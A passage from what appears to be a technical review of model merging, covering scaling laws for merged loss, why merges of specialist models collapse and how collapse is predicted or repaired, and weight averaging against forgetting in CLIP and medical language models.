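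Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic usually beats the best single fine-tuned model. This comparison is unreliable because, on Qwen3 4B, 75% of the individual models reportedly beat the one labelled best, which is impossible. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is clearer, because the merge of all twelve models scored 0.58 points below even the model labelled best.

These results don't measure retention, because most of the benchmarks have little to do with what the models were fine-tuned for. A merge could lose the Italian model's ability in Italian and still count as a success. In a smaller test closer to retention, Hitit and colleagues merged three maths and three medical versions of each Qwen3 model. Most of these merges did about as well in each field as a merge of only that field's three models, although Iso-C and Subspace Boosting showed larger gaps on the 4B model. Because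 the baseline was itself a merge, this test doesn't show how much of each original model's performance survived.

### A scaling law for merging

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, looked for a formula that predicts a merged model's loss. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on nine domains: algebra, analysis, geometry, discrete maths, number theory, physics, chemistry, biology and code. They then made 10,866 merges using plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE.

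For each number of specialists k, they averaged the loss over many different groups of k specialists. The results closely follow

L(N, k) = L\* + B/N^β + (A₀/N^γ)/(k + b),

where N is the number of weights in billions. The first two terms form a floor, which falls as the base model gets larger. The last term is a tail that shrinks as more specialists join the merge, and b is a small correction.

With plain averaging at 32 billion weights, the fitted loss on algebra falls from about 0.254 with one specialist to about 0.213 with all nine. The fit is the sum of a constant floor of 0.207 and a tail that shrinks from 0.046 to 0.006 as specialists are added. Averaged over the nine domains, the measured loss fell from 0.493 to 0.430 at this size, and from 0.816 to 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights. About 90% of the improvement came from the first six specialists.

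The 1/k in the tail follows from averaging. Treat the task vectors as random draws with mean μ and covariance Σ, and suppose the merge adds c times the average of k of them to the base model. The average equals μ plus a random error with covariance Σ/k. Expanding the loss to second order around θ₀ + cμ gives

expected loss ≈ L(θ₀ + cμ) + (c²/2k) Tr(HΣ),

where H is the curvature matrix. The linear term drops out because the error is zero on average. Tr(HΣ) adds up how much the specialists differ in each direction, weighted by how steeply the loss curves there.

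Wang and colleagues used c = 1 for plain averaging and c = 0.8 for task arithmetic, so the theory predicts that the tail for task arithmetic should be 0.8² = 64% as large as the tail for averaging. The published fits for A₀ give ratios close to this, at 61% for algebra, 66% for biology and 67% for geometry.

Wang and colleagues say that larger models are easier to merge because both the floor and the tail shrink. With plain averaging, however, the fitted γ is close to zero in eight of the nine domains, so the tail hardly depends on size. Larger models have a lower loss mainly because their floor is lower, and a lower floor doesn't show that they keep more of each specialist's performance.

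In the same study, the four methods differed by about 2% or less once eight specialists were merged. But the methods were more alike than usual, because all four divided the combined changes by k and the TIES setting kept every change instead of trimming the small ones.

The loss also predicts test scores only loosely. On two Llama models, scores rose quickly up to about three merged specialists and then levelled off, while the loss kept falling. Wang and colleagues don't claim that test scores follow the same law as the loss.

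Developers can still use the law to estimate whether adding more specialists is worthwhile. When fitted to merges of one, two and four specialists, it predicted the loss well for merges of up to nine.

Wang and colleagues also compared merging with joint fine-tuning. They report that merging comes close to the loss of joint fine-tuning while using negligible GPU time. This must refer only to the merging step, because the nine specialists have to be trained first. He and colleagues count that training, so the two papers don't contradict each other on compute.

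### Why can the average loss fall while retention falls?

Wang and colleagues test every merge on all nine domains, including those whose specialists were left out. With k = 1, the algebra loss is an average over nine models, only one of which is the algebra specialist. As k grows, more merges include that specialist, but its share of each merge shrinks.

A simple example separates these effects. Take nine tasks and a model with nine weights, all zero in the base model. Specialist i changes weight i to 1, and task i's loss is half the squared distance from specialist i. The tasks have nothing in common, and the base model's loss on each is 0.5. Averaging k specialists gives these losses:

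| Specialists merged | Task in the merge | Task left out | Average over all nine tasks and all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.889 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.639 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.472 |
| 9 | 0.444 | – | 0.444 |

For a task in the merge, the loss is ½(1 − 1/k), which rises with every specialist added. For a task left out, it is ½(1 + 1/k). A random group of k includes a given task with probability k/9, so the average is

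7/18 + 1/(2k).

The average loss is lowest when all nine specialists are merged, even though that merge keeps only 11% of each specialist's improvement over the base model.

The example also reproduces the pattern Hitit and colleagues found. A single specialist has an average loss of 0.889, worse than the base model's 0.5, but merges of five or more specialists do slightly better than the base model. Averaging mostly removes the damage each specialist does to the other tasks. MergeBench instead tests only tasks whose specialists are in the merge and compares the results with those specialists. This corresponds to the second column, where results get worse as specialists are added.

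The example exaggerates the loss of skills because no task in it benefits from another's training. The domains in the scaling study are closely related, since five are branches of maths and three are sciences. One model, DeepSeek-R1, also generated all the training solutions, so the specialists probably learned similar ways of reasoning. Averaging preserves changes that all the specialists share, so a merge of algebra and geometry may keep much more of each specialist's performance than a merge of maths and safety.

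This limits what the study can show about how low the floor would be for unrelated skills. The shape of the curve is less of a concern, because the same formula still fitted when Wang and colleagues extended the Llama 3B test to 16 domains, including Japanese, Korean, medicine and emotion. But the formula also fits the nine unrelated tasks above, where almost nothing survives, so a good fit is weak evidence that a merge preserves distinct skills.

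### Using several skills in one prompt

People often want a merged model to combine skills in one answer, such as when solving a maths problem written in Japanese. Retention isn't defined for such a prompt unless one of the specialists already has both skills, and high retention on each skill separately doesn't guarantee that the merged model can combine them.

In a model that is linear in its weights, the effects of the specialists' weight changes add up, so a prompt that needs both skills gets both effects. But to solve a maths problem written in Japanese, a real network has to interpret the Japanese before it can do the maths, and one specialist's weight changes can alter the inputs to the layers the other relies on.

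*Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* (Tam and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of whether a merged model can combine skills from different specialists. According to He and colleagues, the image version pairs object categories with visual styles, and the language version pairs tasks with languages, using a small multilingual model called mT5. A merged model might have to do a known task in a language that no specialist was trained to use for that task. He and colleagues consider the design valuable for measuring generalisation, but note that the tasks are fairly simple and the models small.

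MergeBench uses larger models and harder tasks but scores its five domains separately, so a merged model could do well on it even if it can't write code and follow detailed formatting instructions at the same time.

Crisostomi tests combined skills more directly by transferring maths skills across languages and measuring accuracy on a Japanese version of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The method, MERGE³, uses an evolutionary search, which creates many candidate merges and keeps modifying the ones that score best. It estimates the scores from a small number of questions, which reduces the computation needed for evaluation by a factor of up to 50. The search can select for maths ability in Japanese, which a method that only preserves each specialist's separate behaviour cannot do.

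## Why do some merges collapse, and can this be predicted or repaired?

Collapse can mean that a merged model loses one of its specialists' tasks but otherwise works normally, or that the whole network breaks down and does badly even at what the base model could do. Three studies from 2026 try to predict collapse from different measurements. They seem to disagree, partly because they looked at different kinds of collapse.

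### Losing one task out of eight

Cao and colleagues drew 25 random groups of eight specialists from Lots-of-LoRAs, a public collection of low-rank adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. They merged each group and compared the merged model's score on each task with the score of that task's specialist. The worst task lost more than 30% of its score in about two thirds of the groups, and it lost no more than 10% in only one group.

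They also fine-tuned several language models on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and merged all eight specialists of each model. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

| Task | What it asks | Specialist | Average | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 86.1 | 82.5 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? | 90.8 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 27.0 |
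| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 88.0 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 95.3 | 88.3 | 64.4 | 50.5 |
| QQP | Are two questions duplicates? | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 89.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 47.7 |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| WNLI | Does a sentence still follow once a pronoun is replaced? | 78.9 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

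Averaging hardly affected SST-2 and RTE but seriously damaged QQP and WNLI. All five merging methods in the study, including task arithmetic and SLERP (which follows an arc between models instead of a straight line), scored 63.2 on QQP. Five different sets of weights are unlikely to reach the same score by chance. The simplest explanation is that each merged model gave the same answer to every question, which was right 63.2% of the time. Cao and colleagues don't report the models' answers, so this is an inference. If it's correct, the merge lost the task completely, even though its retention on QQP is 72%.

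The WNLI scores differ between methods, so a constant answer doesn't explain them. There are only two possible answers, so a model scoring 19.7 usually chose the wrong one or wrote something that didn't count as an answer. The test seems to have only 71 questions, because every WNLI score published for the Qwen models matches a whole number of correct answers out of 71. Averaging therefore lowered the number of correct answers from 56 to 14. That drop is much too large to be noise, but those 71 questions account for more than half of the reported average loss. Without WNLI, the average loss is 9.2% instead of 17.4%.

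Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the tasks and hardly at all on the merging method. In their statistical tests, differences between tasks were highly significant (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶ on GLUE), while differences between methods were not significant (p = 0.575). Averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP did give almost the same results on Qwen2.5-7B, but DARE lost 62.6% on average on that model, which doesn't fit the conclusion. The study also left out methods that use task data or separate the specialists' directions, so it leaves open whether one of those would have prevented collapse on QQP or WNLI.

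### Distances between hidden states

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer produces for an input. For all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B specialists, Cao and colleagues gave both models the same inputs and measured the distance between their hidden states in the last layer. They then merged each pair and checked whether this distance predicted the loss better than four measures of conflict between the task vectors, such as their cosine similarity and the share of weights that moved in opposite directions.

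Hidden-state distance correlated more strongly with loss than the conflict measures did. Its p-values were between 0.001 and 0.006 for every method except DARE, while those for the conflict measures were all above 0.08. The paper doesn't give the correlations, but with 28 pairs these p-values correspond to about 0.5–0.6 for hidden-state distance and at most 0.33 for the conflict measures. Distance therefore explains about a quarter to a third of the variation in loss. This estimate is uncertain because each specialist appears in seven of the pairs, so the pairs aren't independent.

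For merges of eight models, Cao and colleagues turned the distances dᵢⱼ into similarities,

similarity(i, j) = (d_max − dᵢⱼ) / (d_max − d_min),

where d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest distances in the group. A task's difficulty score is 1 divided by its average similarity to the other tasks. On GLUE with Qwen2.5-3B, WNLI had a difficulty of 4.89 and QQP 2.51, while the other six tasks were between 1.47 and 1.78. In one of the LoRA groups, replacing the most difficult task reduced the worst loss under TIES from 70.8% to between 17.8% and 19.1%.

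The score is less reliable than these examples suggest. In another LoRA group, two tasks with difficulties of 1.62 and 1.94 lost 30–58% and 40–55%, depending on the method, while a task with a difficulty of 2.78 lost at most 16%. The formula also gives the most distant pair in every group a similarity of 0, even if all eight models are close together, so the score can rank tasks within a group but can't be used to judge whether the whole group is safe to merge.

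### What the lower bound proves

Cao and colleagues support the use of hidden-state distance with a theorem. Let Δ now stand for the largest distance between any two specialists' hidden states (the root mean square over inputs). Any merged model must be at least Δ/2 from one of those two specialists, so its mean squared distance from that specialist is at least

Δ²/4.

This follows from the triangle inequality and holds for every possible merge.

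The paper's introduction gives a different lower bound, Δ²d/(2(d + 1)), where d is the number of values in the hidden state. For a large model, this is almost Δ²/2, twice the other bound of Δ²/4. The proof derives this expression as an upper bound on how far the best merge has to be from its specialists. The two expressions are equal only when d = 1. For larger d, the introduction's expression can't be a lower bound, because a point halfway between two specialists' hidden states has a squared distance of exactly Δ²/4 from each.

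The upper bound also assumes that averaging the weights averages the hidden states. Cao and colleagues derive this from linear mode connectivity, but Song and Zheng define that property only in terms of the loss. The loss can stay low everywhere between two networks while the hidden states change in complicated ways. The theorem also assumes that every weighted average of the specialists has the same low training loss. If that were true for each task, averaging could not cause a collapse.

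The larger problem is that the distance between hidden states doesn't determine accuracy. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the first of two hidden values is positive and "no" otherwise. On one of task A's inputs, specialist A has the hidden state (1, 0) and specialist B has (1, 10). The midpoint, (1, 5), is 5 away from both, but all three states give "yes". If the specialists' hidden states are (0.1, 0) and (−0.3, 0) instead, the midpoint, (−0.1, 0), is only 0.2 from specialist A's state but gives "no" where specialist A gives "yes".

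The bound also covers every specialist's behaviour on every input, but a merged model only has to match each specialist on its own task. Under perfect weight disentanglement, for example, specialists can be far apart and still merge without loss. The evidence for hidden-state distance as a warning sign therefore comes from the measured correlation, not the theorem.

### What the base model already knew

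Some specialists may be hard to merge with anything. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) merged each adapter with many random sets of others and used its average performance across those merges as its mergeability score. In one experiment, they trained adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, each correcting the model's wrong answer to a single factual question. The corrections survived merging more often when the base model had already given the right answer nearly as high a probability as the answer it preferred.

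This makes sense if merging keeps only part of each change from fine-tuning. Suppose the right answer scores 0.1 below the model's original top answer before fine-tuning and 0.9 above it afterward. If the gap changes in proportion to the weights, keeping more than 10% of the change is enough to put the right answer ahead. An answer that goes from 0.6 below to 0.4 above needs more than 60%.

Rahamim and colleagues found a similar pattern in 81 tasks from Lots-of-LoRAs, where merged accuracy was higher on tasks the base model did well before fine-tuning. Part of this comes from how merging is measured, because a merge that kept nothing from the adapter would still score about as well as the base model. The least mergeable adapters also changed the weights more, with an average norm of 1.15, compared with 0.57–0.73 for the rest.

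They argue that mergeability depends mainly on the adapter, not on its partners. To test this, they merged the adapters that had survived every random merge with partners of high or low mergeability. The partners' mergeability made almost no difference. But those adapters had already proved robust to random partners, so the test provides little evidence about adapters that survive only some merges.

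### Predicting a breakdown from the weights

In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) studied breakdowns of the whole network. They compared 22 merged models with the base model on six tests of maths, knowledge and reasoning. They called a merge destructive if its average score was more than 10 points below the base model's or its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was above 100. Seven merges were destructive, and the other fifteen scored within about a point of the base model or beat it.

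Their predictor starts from the variance of the task vectors across specialists. If τₖ is specialist k's change to one weight, then

(1/K) Σₖ τₖ² − ((1/K) Σₖ τₖ)² = Varₖ(τₖ).

The left side is the average squared change minus the square of the average change, so it measures how much averaging removes. Lee and colleagues call this interference. If one specialist changes a weight by 3 and another changes it by −1, the interference is 5 − 1 = 4. If both change it by 3, the interference is 9 − 9 = 0.

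To turn this into a prediction, they treat each specialist's change as a shared signal plus independent noise, and use the interference as an estimate of the noise variance. Averaging K specialists divides that variance by K. If the merge then multiplies the average by c, the standard deviation of the noise it adds to each weight is

score = c√(Ī/K),

where Ī is the average interference over the feed-forward layers. These were the only layers they merged in their main comparisons. Their default was c = 1/K.

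They measured nine merges and set a threshold of 1.9 × 10⁻³, between the scores of the harmless and destructive ones. Over all 22 merges, five of the seven destructive ones exceeded the threshold and none of the harmless ones did. Those five scored at least 4.17 × 10⁻³, well above the highest harmless score of 0.23 × 10⁻³. They also predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before testing them and got 12 right. Predicting "harmless" every time would have been right for nine.

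The two missed merges were Qwen2.5-7B Math with a finance model, which scored 37.0 against the base model's 68.1, and Qwen2.5-7B Coder with its own instruction-tuned version, which scored 39.3. In both cases the specialists' weights had changed greatly in much the same direction, which variance can't detect. The average of Coder and its instruction-tuned version is close to Coder, so setting c = ½ puts the merged layers about halfway between the base model and Coder. Both of those models work well, so the collapse seems to come from the distance between them rather than from conflict between the specialists. Leaving the attention layers at the base model's values may have made the collapse worse.

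The size of the task vectors alone predicts collapse better than interference does. When Lee and colleagues replaced the interference term in their formula with the average squared change, the score separated the destructive merges from the harmless ones in all 22 cases. The lowest score for a destructive merge was 21 times the highest score for a harmless one. Predicting collapse in this sample therefore did not require measuring disagreement between the specialists.

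Further training can push a pair of specialists into the dangerous range. Lee and colleagues continued pretraining two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the score was 0.70 × 10⁻³, and the merged model reached 55.4, close to the base model's 56.1. They then trained both specialists for about another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each got better at predicting text in its own domain, but the score rose to 5.19 × 10⁻³ and the merged model's result fell to 35.8, as they had predicted.

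### Relative and absolute measures

Cao and colleagues and Lee and colleagues agree that conflict between the signs of the changes is a poor predictor of collapse. When Lee and colleagues compared each destructive merge in their sample with each harmless one, the harmless merge had more disagreement, relative to the size of its changes, in about 92% of pairs.

Measures like cosine similarity and the share of opposing signs don't depend on the size of the task vectors. Multiplying every task vector by 10 leaves these measures unchanged but raises Lee and colleagues' score tenfold and, in the quadratic approximation, the harm a hundredfold. None of the four weight measures that Cao and colleagues tested depends on size either, so their results show that relative conflict is uninformative but don't rule out that the weights are informative in other ways. Hidden-state distance may have done better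 partly because larger weight changes usually move the hidden states further.

The studies also define failure differently. Cao and colleagues compare the merged model's performance on each task with that of the task's specialist, while Lee and colleagues compare its average score on general tests with the base model's. A merge that returned the base model unchanged would be harmless by Lee and colleagues' definition, even though it would have lost everything the specialists learned.

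Some of the harmless merges barely change the base model. Lee and colleagues multiply an average, which is already divided by K, by c = 1/K, so the merge coefficient used elsewhere is λ = 1/K², or ¼ for two specialists and 1/64 for eight. They also shrink every task vector to the length of the shortest one. When they added the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to the merge of Math and Coder, the score fell from 4.25 × 10⁻³ to 0.04 × 10⁻³ and the merge became harmless, probably because the instruction-tuned model had a very short task vector and the merge therefore left the base model almost unchanged.

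### What PRISM restores

Lee and colleagues' repair method, PRISM, averages the task vectors and then shrinks each weight's average change m towards zero:

new change = sign(m) · max(0, |m| − t), with t = √(2Ī log n).

Here Ī is the interference in that layer and n is the number of merged weights in it. With t = 0.5, a change of 0.7 becomes 0.2 and a change of 0.3 becomes zero. PRISM multiplies the result by c and adds it to the base model.

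In a layer with 100 million weights, t is about six times √Ī, so PRISM keeps very few changes. If fewer than 0.1% of the weights in a matrix would keep a change, PRISM lowers t until about 0.1% do. This minimum applied in every layer of the Qwen2.5-7B merge of Math and Coder, so this fixed minimum rather than the measured interference determined how many changes remained. The final change was 2.2% as long as the plain average.

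The table gives scores in percent. The last four columns test written solutions to maths problems (GSM8K and MATH-500) and programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP):

| Model | Six-test average | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.0 | 83.8 | 38.2 | 56.7 | 63.8 |
| Maths specialist | 61.5 | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 | 56.2 |
| Coding specialist | 64.8 | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 | 68.4 |
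| Plain average, c = ½ | 49.5 | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 27.4 |
| TIES, c = ½ | 61.1 | 65.8 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 43.0 |
| PRISM, c = ½ | 67.8 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 | 62.8 |

PRISM prevents the breakdown, but mostly by returning to the base model. It scores below the base model in every column, in some cases only slightly. On MATH-500 it scores 30.2, compared with 38.2 for the base model and 53.6 for the maths specialist. By Cao and colleagues' measure, this is a 44% loss relative to the specialist.

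PRISM looked better in a separate coding evaluation with different prompts, scoring 65.9 on HumanEval, compared with 62.8 for the base model and 64.6 for the coding specialist. Shrinking the whole average evenly to the same length gave 62.2 on HumanEval and 68.1 on the six general tests. Keeping the change small is therefore enough to avoid the breakdown, although choosing which weights to keep may preserve some coding skill.

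PRISM repaired neither of the two merges that the score had missed, because in both, less than 10% of the interference came from changes in opposite directions. Below that limit, PRISM keeps the plain average so that it doesn't remove changes that only one specialist made.

### Forecasting the damage to each task

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, predict how much one specialist's changes will harm another's task. They start with specialist A and add task B's vector, scaled by α. For a small α, the outputs on A's inputs change by about

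z_A(θ_A + ατ_B) − z_A(θ_A) ≈ αJ_A(θ_A)τ_B,

where z_A contains the model's raw scores for each class and J_A contains their derivatives with respect to the weights. The product J_Aτ_B is a directional derivative. Software can compute it without storing J_A, building the merge or using any labels.

They tested this on the smallest CLIP model with six image tasks, which gives 30 ordered pairs. With α = 0.2, the forecast of accuracy was off by 0.13 percentage points on average, half the error from assuming that accuracy doesn't change. Only 1% of the model's predictions changed at this strength. The forecast identified 82% of these changes, and 79% of the changes it forecast happened. With α = 0.4, the forecast had a correlation of 0.75 with the drop in accuracy across pairs, compared with 0.12 for the cosine similarity between task vectors. This is further evidence against relying on relative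 measures of the weights.

The derivative has to be computed at the specialist. The derivative at the base model is nearly useless here, though it would be convenient because all the tasks share that model. In the earlier example, the output is w₁w₂, both weights are 0 in the base model, specialist A sets w₁ to 1, and B's task vector raises w₂ by 1. The derivative along B's vector equals w₁, so it is 0 at the base model, which predicts no change, and 1 at specialist A, which is exactly how much the output changes when B's vector is added there.

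Hidekel and Raviv computed the derivative at several sets of weights and compared each forecast with the actual change in the outputs. A cosine of 1 would mean that the forecast had exactly the right direction:

| Where they computed the derivative | Distance from specialist A | Cosine with the actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 0 | 0.949 |
| A random direction away from A | Same as the base model | 0.945 |
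| A random direction tilted 45° towards the base model | Same as the base model | 0.352 |
| Another task's specialist | 1.41 times as far | 0.349 |
| Base model | – | 0.122 |

Moving back to the base model worsens the forecast mainly because it undoes A's own fine-tuning; a random move of the same length has little effect. Very early in training, fine-tuning changes how A's outputs respond to B's vector. In two of the specialists, the response had typically turned by 45° after about 16 of the 2,000 training steps, while its strength stayed almost the same.

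The forecast is less accurate over the full distance from the specialist to the merged model. With one derivative computed at the specialist, the predicted accuracy was off by an average of 3.5 to 11.8 percentage points across five merging methods. Computing derivatives a quarter and three quarters of the way to the merge reduced the error to between 1.1 and 3.2 points. But each derivative takes longer to compute than running the network, so for a single merge it's faster to build and test the merged model.

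The forecast saves time when there are many similar merges to compare. Hidekel and Raviv used it to score 60 sets of coefficients around one merged model, which took 1.3 milliseconds per set, compared with 1.56 seconds to build and test each merge. The forecast's ranking and the ranking from building and testing were about equally close to the ranking by accuracy on new images.

The evidence for language models is still thin. With adapters for the small model Pythia-410M, the cosine was 0.92 when measured at the specialist and between 0.23 and 0.68 at the base model, so measuring at the base model was less misleading than in the image tests. The forecast predicted changes in the loss fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But its correlation with the damage to freely generated text was only 0.02, so it can't yet be used to predict whether a merged reasoning model will break down.

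### Correcting a merge with LR-Merge

Hidekel and Raviv use the same derivatives to improve an existing merge. Their method, LR-Merge, adjusts how much of each task vector the merge contains, with a separate coefficient for each block of layers:

1. Start with a merge made by another method, such as RegMean or Iso-C.
2. Compute how each task's outputs respond to every task vector at the current merged weights, using 256 unlabelled inputs per task.
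3. Treat the outputs as linear in the coefficients, and find the coefficients that best reproduce the specialists' predicted labels. A small penalty discourages large adjustments.
4. Apply the coefficients and repeat steps 2 and 3 once.

Step 3 has a single best solution and doesn't require running any candidate merge. The derivatives come from the merged model this time because that is the model LR-Merge changes.

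On eight image tasks with the smallest CLIP model, LR-Merge raised RegMean's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.7% and Iso-C's from 83.9% to 85.4%. With 20 tasks, it raised RegMean's accuracy from 71.1% to 77.3%. It didn't improve AdaRank's merge, which had already been tuned on the test images (86.6% before and 86.3% after).

On six tasks, LR-Merge raised RegMean's score from 87.5% to 90.6%, closing about half the gap to the specialists' 93.8%. The same procedure with derivatives from the base model lowered RegMean's score to 83.7%. Optimising the coefficients through the real merged network did no better than LR-Merge and took about 3.6 times as long.

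LR-Merge moves a working merge closer to its specialists and needs both those specialists and some inputs from every task. PRISM moves a collapsed merge back towards the base model and needs only the weights. Hidekel and Raviv didn't test LR-Merge on a language model that had collapsed, and the method's linear approximation may not be accurate enough for such a large change.

### Different predictors for different methods

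A pair of specialists that merges well with one method may not merge well with another. In *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026), Zhou, Zhao and colleagues merged all 190 pairs of 20 image specialists with five methods. They computed 28 measures for each pair before merging and predicted retention from a weighted sum of them, fitting separate weights for each method. For pairs that included a task left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual retention was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the method and the size of the CLIP model.

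With averaging, TSV-Merge and DARE, the most useful measures included how similar the two models' activations were and how much their strongest input directions overlapped. With task arithmetic and TIES, the distance between the task vectors mattered more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that mergeability depends on the merging method and the partner model, whereas Rahamim and colleagues suggest it is a fixed property of one model.

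It is surprising that different measures predict success for averaging and task arithmetic, because for two specialists the methods are the same formula with a different λ. Changing the step size must therefore be enough to change which measures predict success, even when the merge direction stays the same.

Pairs whose strongest input directions overlapped more tended to merge better, and this effect was largest for TSV-Merge. The result also conflicts with the reasoning behind that method, which treats shared directions as a source of interference. Overlap probably goes with better merging because related tasks use similar directions and also interfere with each other less.

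One measure, the distance between the gradients of the two models' losses on ten examples per task, was important for all five methods. Pairs with similar gradients merged better. Removing all the gradient measures reduced the average correlation by 0.15 on one CLIP model and 0.13 on the other, more than removing any other group. Zhou and colleagues also tried to make specialists easier to merge by penalising large gradients during fine-tuning. This kept the models closer to the base model, but retention rose by only about 0.4 percentage points on average.

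## Can merging prevent forgetting when tasks come one after another?

When tasks arrive over months or years, a team can't wait until it has every specialist before merging. It can average each fine-tuned model with the model it was trained from, pull the weights back towards their old values during training, or train a specialist for each new task and add it to a running merge. Any of these methods could protect old skills only because the model learns less of the new task, so a fair test has to measure performance on both old and new tasks.

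### Averaging a model with its own base

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced a method called WiSE-FT for image models such as CLIP. Before fine-tuning, CLIP recognises objects fairly well in photos, sketches and sculptures alike. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet photos improves its accuracy on those photos but lowers it on most other kinds of image. WiSE-FT averages the weights from before and after:

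θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ = θ₀ + ατ,

where θ₁ is the fine-tuned model and α is between 0 and 1. This is task arithmetic with a single task vector and λ = α.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a large CLIP model. The last column is its average accuracy on five variants of ImageNet, including sketches, artistic renditions and photos that an older network had misclassified.

| Model | ImageNet | Five variants |
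|---|---|---|
| Base model (α = 0) | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned model (α = 1) | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| WiSE-FT, best α for each column | 87.1 | 77.4 |

As α rises from 0 to 1, the two accuracies trace a curve from the base model to the fine-tuned one. Using the fine-tuned model for a random share α of the images and the base model for the rest would give a straight line between the same endpoints. On ImageNet and all five variants, WiSE-FT did at least as well as this line at every α. Some bend is expected because, in the earlier quadratic example, half of a weight change gave 75% of the improvement with 25% of the harm. But the halfway point in that example is only a good compromise, whereas the model at α = 0.5 is more accurate than both the base and fine-tuned models in both columns.

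One reason is that the two models make different mistakes. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. Suppose the base model scores a sketch of a lemon 4 for "lemon" and 1 for "orange", while the fine-tuned model scores it 1.5 and 2. The averages are 2.75 and 1.5, so the averaged model answers "lemon", as the more confident base model did. Wortsman and colleagues found that the base model was generally more confident on the variants and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ordinary ImageNet photos, so the average tended to follow the better model for each kind of image.

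Fine-tuning the whole network may also move the weights too far. If the loss on some test images is quadratic in α, the halfway model beats the fine-tuned model (α = 1) when the loss is lowest at an α below 0.75, and beats the base model (α = 0) when the loss is lowest at an α above 0.25. Both conditions can hold if fine-tuning fits peculiarities of the training photos. Wortsman and colleagues cite a similar conjecture, that averaged weights lie closer to the centre of a low-loss region, but leave the explanation open.

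WiSE-FT also makes the choice of training settings matter less. Two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but accuracy on the variants differed by up to 8 points. Trying another α takes much less compute than trying another learning rate, because it requires no training.

Setting α to 0.5 also raised accuracy on the fine-tuning task, by 0.6 to 2.8 points on seven image datasets. However, the ImageNet variants show the same kinds of object as the training photos, so both models were doing nearly the same task, and keeping an unrelated skill is harder.

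Fine-tuning can also make a language model's answers less varied. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies WiSE-FT to this problem in maths by averaging the weights of an early and a late SFT checkpoint. It reports that the averaged model kept the late checkpoint's accuracy on a single attempt and recovered the early checkpoint's variety, so at least one of several attempts was more likely to be right. RL starting from the averaged model reached higher accuracy with less data than RL from either checkpoint.

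### Instruction following in medical models

Developers of medical language models often use merging to restore instruction following. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) started with GatorTronLlama, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on another 282 billion tokens of medical papers, guidelines and hospital notes. It scored 22.4% on IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions, compared with 52.5% for Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

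GatorTronLlama and the instruction-tuned model were merged using plain averaging and SLERP. A SLERP merge with 70% of the weight on the instruction-tuned model scored 51.7% on IFEval, or 98.3% of that model's score. It also averaged 69.7% on medical knowledge, slightly above both GatorTronLlama (69.0%) and the instruction-tuned model (68.5%). A merge with 40% of the weight on the instruction-tuned model reached 70.4%.

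The merge appears to lose nothing, but the medical tests could hardly have detected a loss because the two original models score only half a point apart on them. Even a merge that discarded all the medical training would have scored about 68.5%.

The study also doesn't clearly show that merging reverses forgetting, because GatorTronLlama was built from the version of Llama without instruction tuning and so never had Meta's instruction training to forget. The merge combined two specialized models with a shared base and gave the medical one a skill it lacked.

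Five clinical writing tasks, such as summarising a hospital stay, are a better test of medical skill. The 40% SLERP merge scored higher than GatorTronLlama on all five, before and after fine-tuning on each task. With 64 training examples for summarising X-ray reports, it matched GatorTronLlama with 256. After fine-tuning, an equal-weight average did worse than GatorTronLlama on two of the five tasks. The scores measure similarity to reference texts, and Lyu and colleagues did not have clinicians check whether the summaries were correct.

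Making nine merges took 40 minutes, while fine-tuning GatorTronLlama on 409,593 medical instructions took over 18 hours on the same GPU. This comparison leaves out the time Meta spent on instruction tuning, which the merges reuse.

Other developers average a medical model with the model it was trained from. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes training instruction-tuned Mistral and Qwen models on medical text, then merging each with its original version. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) applies the same method to five specialist medical models, using validation data to choose a merging proportion of 10%, 25% or 50%.

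### Averaging during training

Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Soup to Go*, average the weights while the model is still learning, which gives it a chance to recover what each average takes away. Their method, Sequential Fine-tuning with Averaging (SFA), works as follows:

1. Keep a copy of θ_A, the weights after all earlier tasks.
2. Train on the new task for a fraction p of the planned steps.
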